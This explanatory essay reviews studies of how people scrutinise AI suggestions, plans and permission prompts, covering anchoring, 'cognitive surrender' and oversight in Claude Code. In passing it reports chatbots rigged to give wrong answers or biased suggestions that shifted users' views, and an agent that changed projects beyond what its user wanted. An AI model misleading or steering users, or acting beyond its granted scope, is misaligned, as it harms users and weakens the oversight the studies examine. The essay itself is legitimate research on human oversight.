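The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have given when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. All five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when nobody had seen them, on at least 28% when the labels appeared in a line of text, and on 38% when they were highlighted. Most of the shift therefore came from seeing the labels at all, and highlighting, which works more like a default, added a smaller amount.

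The suggestions also changed what someone would conclude from the results. In the group without suggestions, the label for people who said they had based their vaccination decision on data appeared 4 times. It was the rarest of three personal motives, behind wanting to get back to normal (16) and not wanting to catch the virus (21). Among people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, it appeared 19 times and tied for second place. A health department might drop the statistics from its leaflets if it saw the first count, but print more of them if it saw the second.

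The people with suggestions may not have labelled worse. They were not specialists, the task was ambiguous, and people working without help often disagreed with one another. Someone new to a set of labels may reasonably take a suggestion as a hint about what a label means. People with suggestions did not fail the built-in comprehension questions significantly more often. Schroeder and colleagues also consider that GPT-4 may have used a different concept for some labels, in which case the suggestions changed what the labels measured.

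Showing people an AI's suggestions before they label data undermines some common ways of checking the labels. Researchers often treat agreement between people as a sign that labels are reliable, but people who have all seen the same suggestions will agree more whether or not the suggestions are good. Scoring the AI against labels that people chose after seeing its suggestions has the same problem. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the AI finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

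A second AI model may not be a very independent check either. Meta's Llama model scored 0.44 when compared with the people who had worked alone and 0.62 when compared with GPT-4, so the two models were closer to each other than either was to people.

People took between 66 and 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 without, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident with the suggestions. A manager who spends a full minute on each of the assistant's labels and feels sure of them may still have shifted a long way toward the assistant's suggestions.

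However, community workers had written the 20 labels, and the AI only applied them. The experiment therefore shows how suggestions affect sorting within a fixed set of categories, but not whether people question the categories themselves.

### What trained analysts keep, rename, delete and add

Qualitative researchers question sets of categories as part of their job. They attach short labels, called codes, to passages of interviews or other texts, and then group the codes into broader themes. In *DeTAILS*, Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) gave 18 qualitative researchers a tool in which an AI model proposes the codes and themes and the researcher can edit everything. Each person analysed 30 discussions from a Reddit forum they already knew.

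The 18 researchers kept nearly all of the AI's output. On the F1 scale, where 1 means that the researcher left the output unchanged, the first round of codes scored 0.90 on average and the later application of the codes to more text scored 0.97. The themes scored 1.00 because none of the researchers changed which codes belonged to which theme, although they could drag codes between themes.

The themes came last, after the researchers had corrected the underlying codes, so perhaps little was left to fix. Still, readers of a study remember its themes, which correspond to the manager's seven categories. Sharma and colleagues also observed that the researchers questioned the AI's output more than their own assumptions. The analysis also took only about 33 minutes, compared with the seven to eight hours that Sharma and colleagues say is typical by hand, and one participant said that in a real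 study she would spend "probably a week" checking.

In *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (Nyaaba, Min and colleagues, 2026), three experienced researchers each used a customised GPT model to code an interview about teacher education in Ghana, then revised its output with tracked changes. They made 38 substantive interventions (15, 15 and 8). Rewording was the most common, with 18 cases. Another 12 were comments, 5 added a code or a quotation, and only 3 deleted or replaced a category.

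In one of those three, the AI had proposed the category "Professional (dis)engagement". The researcher objected that the lecturer in the interview was carrying on under strain, not withdrawing from work, and renamed the category "Professional challenges". The original label might have led a college to try to motivate its lecturers when the problem was how it assigned them.

Other changes are harder to judge, because an analyst who overrules the AI can also be wrong. Another researcher changed "time and effort" in the AI's explanation of a passage to "emotional labor and professional strain". The new wording may be closer to what the lecturer meant, or it may mostly reflect the researcher's own experience of teaching in similar settings.

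As for what people add, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, built a list of 67 codes for what American teachers ask an AI assistant to do. Language models proposed labels for some 21,000 short exchanges, and researchers decided which to keep, merge or drop. Three trained coders then applied the list to 2,560 messages that no model had labelled beforehand, and found five things missing:

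- teaching that draws on students' cultural backgrounds
- foreign-language lessons
- classroom routines (the list covered only misbehaviour by individual students)
- school and community events
- school district budgets

The models had reviewed about eight times as much material without proposing the five additions as separate codes. This may be partly because the new messages came from a later period, when teachers used the assistant differently. People had made the final decision on every code, so they were also partly responsible for the gaps. The additions required only one new category, and the six broad domains at the top of the list did not change.

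Liu and colleagues had found some earlier gaps with less work. They let the model answer "Other" if no code fitted, had it give a reason, and read all of those answers, which is how homeschooling got onto the list. The manager's "other" category could serve the same purpose if somebody reads it, but it would not reveal the problem with online changes, because each of those five complaints fits well under a department.

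### Why some people overrule the categories

The four studies used different people and measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

| Study | Who reviewed the AI's labels | What they did | Comparison group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Online workers, about a minute per quote | Adopted most labels | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | 18 researchers in a single session | Kept nearly all codes and every theme | No |
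| Nyaaba and colleagues | 3 researchers who knew the setting | Mostly reworded, replaced a few categories | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 trained coders reading new messages | Added 5 codes to 67 | No |

There is only weak evidence that training explains how much of an AI's work people keep. Sharma and colleagues compared six novices, six researchers with moderate experience and six experts, and found no significant difference in how much they kept. With only six people per group, they could easily have missed a difference, and they warn against concluding that expertise doesn't matter.

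Knowing the subject clearly helped in Ghana, where the researchers could tell that a label didn't match how colleges there work. But the researchers in Sharma and colleagues' study left every theme unchanged, even though they had picked forums they were familiar with. Having read the particular texts may matter more. Someone who has gone through one interview line by line can notice that "disengagement" is wrong, but someone who has skimmed 30 discussions in half an hour probably can't. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) includes this close reading in its recommended procedure. In its worked example, the researchers read and organised the interviews before they ran the model, so they could recognise when its suggestions departed from what people had meant. They then merged duplicate codes, reworded vague ones and threw out those that oversimplified.

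The people in the smaller studies also had reasons to look for faults. Nyaaba and colleagues' three researchers were co-analysts in a project about how people assert control over AI codes, and Liu and colleagues' coders were there to test the list. That doesn't make their corrections wrong, but an ordinary user has no such assignment. People in this field may also be warier than most. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Kirsten, Borgert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 researchers about AI in qualitative analysis, and autonomy was already a concern among them.

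Counting edits doesn't show how strongly the AI's categories anchored someone, because even many edits can leave the underlying structure in place. Suppose the manager renames "customer service" to "staff behaviour", splits "delivery" into late and lost parcels, and deletes "other". The manager looks like an active reviewer, but the categories still follow the departments. Testing for anchoring would require randomly assigning trained analysts to work with or without the AI's categories and comparing the results. The three studies of trained people had no group without AI. The closest evidence is a 2024 experiment by Choi and colleagues, summarised by Schroeder and colleagues, in which analysts who had seen a language model's list of topics produced different lists of their own from those who hadn't.

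On this evidence, trained people who know the material catch bad labels and missing ones. Little is known about whether they would have chosen a different overall structure without the AI.

### Designs that stay close to the AI's example

An AI-proposed design gives people an example to work from, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. In a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, people sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar with access to an AI image generator, an image search engine or neither. According to *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on a sketching tool meant to reduce fixation, those with the image generator showed more fixation and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) adds that they often imitated visual elements of the AI's images.

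A year later, Hou and colleagues found the opposite in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026). In their study, generative AI improved creative performance when people were coming up with ideas, and an analysis of video recordings linked the improvement to less fixation and more wide-ranging thought.

Participants in the 2024 experiment started with an example design, and some of their fixation moved from that example to the AI's images, which may help to explain the difference. An AI proposal can therefore reduce fixation on one example while increasing it on another. If researchers compare the results only with the original example, AI will seem to reduce fixation, but if they compare them with the AI's images, it may seem to increase it. Anyone who claims that AI reduces fixation ought to specify which example they mean. Hou and colleagues' result may also have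 another cause, such as a different task or a better model.

*Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) extends the question from pictures to working prototypes. In its design sessions, people described what they wanted from a health display, and generative AI turned their ideas into clickable prototypes. Before such tools, this took a designer or participants with design skills. Now that the AI does part of the work, it is harder to tell whether a feature reflects what the participant wanted or what the system supplied. The sessions had no controlled comparison, but the situation is common. For example, a user who asks for a sleep tracker may get one with a daily score they never requested, then spend an hour refining how the score works.

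Staying close to an example also has benefits. *Innovating with Generative AI* describes research on online design contests, where average quality is higher and originality much lower when entrants can see the leading submissions. Originality matters little in a spreadsheet of complaints, and a manager with no experience of sorting them will probably do better with the assistant's seven categories than with a list made up in five minutes.

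In Doshi and Hauser's (2024) story-writing experiment, AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative on average but also more similar to one another. If similar assistants give many shops nearly the same categories, each shop may be slightly better off, but all of them may overlook the same problems.

These experiments involved pictures, stories and product ideas. It is uncertain how far the findings apply to program layouts, which are more constrained because some layouts don't work.

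### Whether people notice the influence

Experiments with deliberately biased writing assistants are useful here because the researchers know which way the AI was pushing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some had an assistant set up to argue one side, and their views in a later survey had shifted toward that side. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of shift in two more experiments with 2,582 people, and most participants were unaware of the bias (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and many people presumably already had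 views on these.

The interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest why people don't notice that suggestions are changing the direction of their writing. The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, and in that sense they were. One had planned to write mostly about the good sides of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another saw in the replay that they had drifted from their original neutral position and was "fine with it". Both had examined each suggestion, but neither seems to have considered the suggestions' overall effect. Some participants did notice. One remarked on how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use them, but still accepted a few.

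An assistant that sorts complaints isn't arguing for a position, so the size of these opinion shifts is weak evidence of how much its categories influence people. The feeling of control probably does carry over to sorting. A manager who could have changed any of the seven categories will feel that the result is their own, and will say so if asked.

Telling people about the influence may not change what they accept. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. The writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more positive when they used AI. They objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after learning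 about them. When the researchers used their data to train models that reduced the distortions, users accepted the text less often. Knowingly keeping distorted text is a choice, which is closer to delegated acceptance than to being misled.

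## Why a finished-looking proposal gets less scrutiny

Whether a plan is worth checking depends partly on how likely it is to be bad. This is hard to know without checking, so people guess from what they can see at a glance.

The assistant's reply about the 400 complaints looks fine at a glance. The category names are short, the steps are numbered and nothing is misspelled. It also looks complete because every complaint will fit somewhere, though that is true of any list that ends in "other". The tone is probably confident, and if the assistant explains why seven is a good number of categories, the choice looks considered too. Approving many requests in a row can also wear down a user's attention, but these cues can reduce scrutiny of even the first plan a user sees.

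### What polish used to show

When a person has made a proposal, a finished look is reasonable evidence of care. A colleague who hands over a tidy plan has probably spent an afternoon on it and noticed the worst problems along the way. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research papers written by AI agents, argues that a polished manuscript no longer suggests even that its author spent time on the presentation. Agents produce clean figures and smooth prose by default, so a hasty study with thin results can look as professional as a careful one.

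A cue is evidence of quality only if it is more common among sound proposals than among bad ones. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{polished})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{polished})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{bad})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{bad})}$$

Say that four plans in five are sound, so the odds before looking are 4 to 1. Among plans from colleagues, 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the bad ones are polished. The last fraction is then 4, the odds rise to 16 to 1, and a polished plan has a 94% chance of being sound. If an AI system polishes 99% of its plans, sound or bad, the last fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 80%. A manager who reads the AI's plan with habits learned from colleagues will put the risk of a bad plan at 6% when it is really 20%. (All these numbers are invented.)

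### Length, tone and explanations

People respond to the look of an AI answer even when it has no bearing on quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one set of experiments, making the explanation longer or its wording more certain raised people's confidence in the answer. The extra length did not make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

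When Steyvers and colleagues matched how confident an answer's wording sounded to the probability the model assigned to that answer, people became better at spotting wrong answers. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are long out of date, but people's response to a long explanation has probably changed less than the models have.

The speed at which AI text appears also affects how people judge its quality. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people rated the text highest when it appeared at 600 words per minute, slightly faster than average reading speed. A designer sets that speed, and it is unrelated to how good the text is.

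Ghosh and colleagues note that explanations alone often fail to reduce overreliance, and can increase it by making users more confident in the system. This happens even though an explanation ought to be a better cue than speed or length, since users can read the reasons and judge them. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. They used forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, with written explanations that had scored well for clarity and plausibility. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they were associated with higher confidence. A comparison with placebo explanations suggested that this was due to the presence of text rather than its content.

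The judges in that study were two language models standing in for human readers, so it is weak evidence about people. It is still relevant to having a second AI model review a plan. In one task, the judges were worse at flagging forecasts based on abnormal data when the forecasts came with an explanation.

The style of an explanation may matter less than expected. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. The subject matter made more difference, as people's confidence tracked their accuracy better with census data than with data about students.

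### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keep reasoning about the whole. Surrender can be delegated, if people decide to defer, or undelegated, if, as Shaw and Nave put it, they do not know when or why they have deferred.

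The three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials (a trial is one person answering one question). Everyone got seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

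Participants with AI access could use a chatbot built on GPT-4o, shown next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, always with a short rationale. The first experiment compared 238 people with the chatbot to 121 without it.

| First experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
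| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time and its right answers 92.7% of the time. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but omits that this figure covers only puzzles where they opened the chat. They opened it on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

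Even the 42% overstates the harm. People without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer, so some people who followed bad advice would have made the mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure.

Average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the others.

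Time pressure explains only part of this. In the second experiment, people with a 30-second limit followed wrong answers on 72% of the puzzles where they had opened the chat, compared with 75% for people with no limit. But in a pooled analysis of all three experiments, people surrendered more under time pressure.

Money and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Once they had opened the chat, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also rejected fewer right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%, so they had not simply become more suspicious. By the $d'$ measure used earlier for reviewers, their ability to tell good advice from bad was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the control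 group. But they still followed most of the wrong answers, and because Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, nobody can say which of the two caused the improvement. Feedback seems more likely, since people would have learned from it quite quickly that the chatbot was unreliable.

### From puzzles to plans

Shaw and Nave could count errors because each of those puzzles had a right answer. There is no right answer for the seven complaint categories, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of how often people accept unsuitable plans.

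The behavior behind it could still carry over, and some features of planning should make it worse. Checking the 10-cent answer to the bat-and-ball question takes seconds, because a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. People who skip a check that short seem unlikely to spend ten minutes checking a plan. Sorting complaints by department is also the first idea many people would have, so, like the 10-cent answer, it doesn't feel like something to question. And plans rarely get the feedback that may have helped in the third experiment, because nobody marks the categories right or wrong after the manager approves them.

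On the other hand, participants had little reason to care about the puzzles. The manager has to use the proposal, and people may look harder at work that is their own. The rise in confidence is the finding most likely to carry over, because it did not depend on the chatbot being right.

Sometimes the best response to an open-ended task is to wait before choosing. The manager could read fifty complaints before settling on any categories. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that people are less likely to hold off when they have an AI answer, even when the answer is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. The study deliberately used an AI that was almost always wrong, so it is still unknown whether people suspend judgment as rarely when the advice is usually good.

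*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) applies the idea of cognitive surrender to software teams. A team that accepts an AI's design without working through it gradually loses its understanding of its own system and is too confident to notice. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from experiments like Shaw and Nave's, and the size of the effect in real teams is unknown.

### What users do when Claude produces something

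Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (February 2026) provides evidence from ordinary use. It covers 9,830 conversations, each with several exchanges, from one week in January on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. A language model checked each conversation for 11 behaviors that Anthropic considers signs of skilled AI use.

Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool, in 12.3% of the conversations. Users in these conversations gave more direction but voiced fewer doubts.

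| Behavior | Artifact conversations compared with others (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Providing examples | +13.4 |
| Iterating on the work | +9.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

The drops are small in absolute terms. Users pointed out missing context in about 52 fewer conversations per 1,000 when there was an artifact than when there wasn't.

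Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished. It also suggests that factual precision may matter less in tasks that produce artifacts, such as designing a screen, or that users may check artifacts outside the chat by running the code, trying out the app or sending a draft to a colleague. The last explanation seems a serious possibility for code, because running a program is usually a better test than asking Claude to explain it. It is less convincing for categories and plans, which can't be run, though a colleague could look them over.

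Some of the 5.2-point drop could also reflect better instructions, an explanation Anthropic doesn't list. Users who state the goal, the format and some examples at the start leave out less context, so they have less missing context to point out later.

Users iterated in 85.7% of conversations, refining the work over several messages instead of accepting the first response and moving on. These conversations were 5.6 times as likely as the others to include a user questioning Claude's reasoning, and four times as likely to include a user identifying missing context. Anthropic stresses that the findings are correlational, so they don't show that iterating makes people more critical. A harder task or a more careful user could produce both behaviors. The two also overlap by definition, since someone who challenges the reasoning behind a first response has usually not accepted it and moved on.

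In the artifact conversations, users iterated more but questioned less. A manager who asks for a bolder chart, then a different color, then one more column is refining the work without checking whether the categories make sense.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Chat logs don't record what people think while they read. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks. Participants rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the result. They reported thinking critically about the task in 59% of the examples.

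Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking (the regression coefficient was −0.69, and $e^{-0.69}$ is about 0.50). An extra point of self-confidence was associated with about 30% higher odds, and an extra point of confidence in evaluating the output with about 36% higher odds. General trust in AI made no significant difference once the regression included these task-specific ratings.

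In the study by Lee and colleagues, participants reported that evaluating took less effort with AI than without it in 55% of the examples where the question applied. People who were more confident in the AI reported less effort. Those who were more confident in themselves reported more, and Lee and colleagues suggest this is because people who could do the task themselves engage more actively with what the AI produces.

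When participants explained why they hadn't thought critically, they most often cited trust in the AI (83 of the 319). One, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional, said, "I just never thought about it." Others didn't know enough to inspect the answer (58), considered the task trivial (55) or lacked time (44). A salesperson with a daily quota said the whole point of using AI was to save time.

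Some of this low scrutiny is sensible, since people are presumably more confident in AI on easy tasks, where there are fewer mistakes to catch. The link between confidence and low scrutiny therefore doesn't prove that confidence causes carelessness. The study also relies on people's own accounts, and pilots in the earlier cockpit research misremembered what they had checked.

In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) asked 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye the same three questions about confidence. Confidence did not directly predict whether students reported critical thinking, but two habits did: dividing and coordinating the work with the AI, and actively reworking its output.

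The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. Akgun and Toker asked about confidence in general, while Lee and colleagues asked about specific tasks. The students' three answers tended to rise and fall together, so Akgun and Toker combined them into one score. If confidence in the AI lowers scrutiny and confidence in oneself raises it, the two effects could cancel out in a combined score.

The students who reported reworking the AI's draft most also tended to be those whose work it had shaped most (the correlation was about 0.5). This fits the earlier point that users can make many edits and still leave the AI's structure in place.

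### Is it rational to check so little?

If AI output is usually good, perhaps people are right not to look closely. Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their own figures support this. Let *q* be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. People with the chatbot do better than people without it when

$$0.710\,q + 0.315\,(1 - q) > 0.458$$

which is true whenever *q* is above about 0.36. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people who behaved as they did in the experiment would answer 69% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 46% on their own.

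This compares using AI with not using it, but a manager who already has a plan on the screen has to choose between accepting it and checking it. In a hypothetical set of 100 AI choices, 90 are details like column order and 10 are structural, like the one-category rule. Each has a 5% chance of being bad. A bad detail takes 20 minutes to fix later, and a bad structural choice takes 40 hours. A check takes ten minutes and catches three-quarters of faults.

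| What the manager does | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes of rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Checks everything | 1,000 | 323 | 1,323 |
| Checks ten choices at random | 100 | 1,193 | 1,293 |
| Checks the ten structural choices | 100 | 390 | 490 |

Checking only the ten choices that matter is much better than either accepting or checking all 100. Accepting all 100 is slightly better than checking them all, so the defense of low scrutiny holds up only against the advice to check everything. But if all 100 choices look equally finished, polish won't help the manager find the ten that matter, and choosing what to check by appearance is no better than choosing at random.

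Checking selectively works only for choices the manager has noticed. Lee and colleagues warn that people who think critically only when the stakes are high may lose the skill through lack of practice, which is a reason to check some minor choices too.

People learn how reliable an AI is from the faults they find, but faults in a plan often surface late or never. For example, nobody may notice that customer service complaints are going uncounted. If 10% of an assistant's plans are bad but only one bad plan in five ever comes to light, a manager going by experience will put the rate at 2%. Suppose a missed fault wastes five hours, and a ten-minute check catches three-quarters of faults. At a rate of 2%, the check saves 4.5 minutes on average and isn't worth making. At the true rate of 10%, it saves 22.5 minutes, more than twice the time it takes.

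## What people check when asked to approve a plan or an action

Many agents ask the user for approval at two stages. Before starting, an agent may show a plan, usually a list of steps in ordinary language. During the work, it may show permission prompts, each for a single action such as running a command or changing a file. The assistant's four steps for the complaints are a plan. Once the manager has approved them, a coding agent doing the same job might ask permission to run `python3 clean.py`.

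The 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, watching them work and reviewing the results afterwards. At an approval step, however, the agent stops and waits, which gives users a chance to check what it proposes, even if they approve without looking.

### What plans and prompts leave out

A plan shows the overall approach before anyone has built on it, when it is still easy to change. It usually leaves out the rules inside each step, such as the one-category rule for the complaints. Most plans also omit the approaches the agent rejected, although the planning tool in *Waypoint* (2026) includes them for unusual decisions.

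A permission prompt shows the exact command, but often not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Likewise, the manager could not tell from `python3 clean.py` which complaints the script treats as duplicates. Poor review by users contributed to 105 of the 290 problems. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for them to judge (a few reports involved both).

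A prompt also covers only one action, so the user has to work out whether that action fits the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent used that access to change other projects, which the interviewee hadn't wanted.

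### How well people judge plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested approval of plans and of actions with 248 people. Each person did six everyday tasks with an AI agent in a simulation. About half could edit the agent's plan, and the others had to accept it unchanged. Within each half, some approved or corrected every action, while the others let the agent run on its own. Three of the six plans contained a fault.

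The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now many generations old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to current agents. The study is still useful evidence of how people judge a plan that looks reasonable.

For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues graded the plans from 1 to 5 and scored the answers for what they call calibrated trust:

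$$CT_p = \mathbb{I}(\text{trust} = \text{yes},\ \text{grade} = 5) + \mathbb{I}(\text{trust} = \text{no},\ \text{grade} < 5)$$

Each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if both conditions in its brackets hold and 0 otherwise. A person therefore scores 1 for trusting a top-grade plan or distrusting any other plan, and 0 otherwise.

In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 US dollars. The plan's two main steps were to log in and to carry out both transactions. A tutorial had explained that the agent turns each main step into a single action, so it would buy the euros but never sell the dollars. The plan's grade was 2. Participants scored 0 for trusting it and 1 for distrusting it. Participants who could edit the plan could repair it by splitting the second step in two, and would then score 1 for trusting it.

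The average score was about 0.50 in all four groups. Someone who trusted every original plan without reading it would also score 0.50, getting 1 on each of the three sound plans and 0 on each of the three flawed ones.

The table shows the results for participants who let the agent run on its own. Of these, 63 could not edit the plans and 61 could.

| Task | Trusted the plan (no editing) | Original grade | Average grade with editing | Correct outcomes, no editing | Correct outcomes, with editing |
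|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 89% | 2 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Repay a credit card | 79% | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 90% | 3 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | 94% | 5 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 87% | 5 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 81% | 5 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

People's trust in a plan had little to do with whether it worked. They trusted the currency plan, which never worked, about as often as the flight plan, which nearly always did. The trip to Japan went wrong in a different way, which nobody could have seen in the plan. The plan called for the user to select a route, but the agent, running on its own, usually picked one itself, and its choice didn't match the request.

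The trip plan also shows a weakness in the scoring. Trusting that plan earned a score of 1 although it almost always ended badly, and trusting the credit card plan earned a 0 although it worked 78% of the time. Calibrated trust therefore measures agreement with the researchers' grades, which is not quite the same as good judgment about outcomes. But scoring the answers against outcomes wouldn't make the participants look much better, because 79% to 94% of them trusted each plan, even though the plans' success rates ranged from 0% to 98%.

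Letting participants edit the plans did not improve calibrated trust on any task, and lowered it on the alarm task. Across all participants, editing significantly improved the currency plan but significantly worsened four others, including all three that had been sound. Correct outcomes became more common for the currency exchange and less common for the alarms. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but they often changed the wrong things. Those who could edit also found the work more mentally demanding and felt less confident in the plans. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", but added that a couple had clearly needed another look.

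Approving each action clearly helped in only one task, the trip. Outcomes were correct 22% or 23% of the time when people checked each action, including the choice of route, and 3% to 6% of the time when they didn't.

These results may understate how well people review plans for their own tasks. The participants were handling imaginary money for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result. They also had to understand how the agent turned steps into actions to find the faults, and they had learned this only minutes earlier. The faults that Ghosh and colleagues planted in plans for writing tasks, such as a missing step, didn't require that knowledge. A manager might notice that a plan ignores suppliers more quickly than that one of its steps contains two transactions.

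### Approvals in Claude Code

In real use, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts.

Most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

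The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected harmless commands. If it was 3%, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, then $d'$ (the earlier measure of how well reviewers tell bad from sound) fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2, which means that testers who had answered 50 prompts could barely tell a dangerous command from a harmless one.

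Habit may not be the only explanation for the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

The testers were also not working in their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is unclear which effect was larger.

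Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing most approval prompts in Claude Code with an automated check by default. In the same test, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Because the figures support Anthropic's own product decision, an independent replication would be valuable. But the figures would have to be very far off to change the conclusion, since people would still let through more than half of the dangerous commands even if they caught three times as many.

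People can do much better with a short series of approval requests in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. One group of 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They approved 94.1% of the requested actions and 40.3% of the unrequested ones, for a $d'$ of about 1.8.

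Not all of those approvals were oversights. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that many travelers might welcome. Twelve let it read the user's bank transactions, and only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Unrequested actions also came up far more often in the study than dangerous commands do in real coding work, which probably kept people alert.

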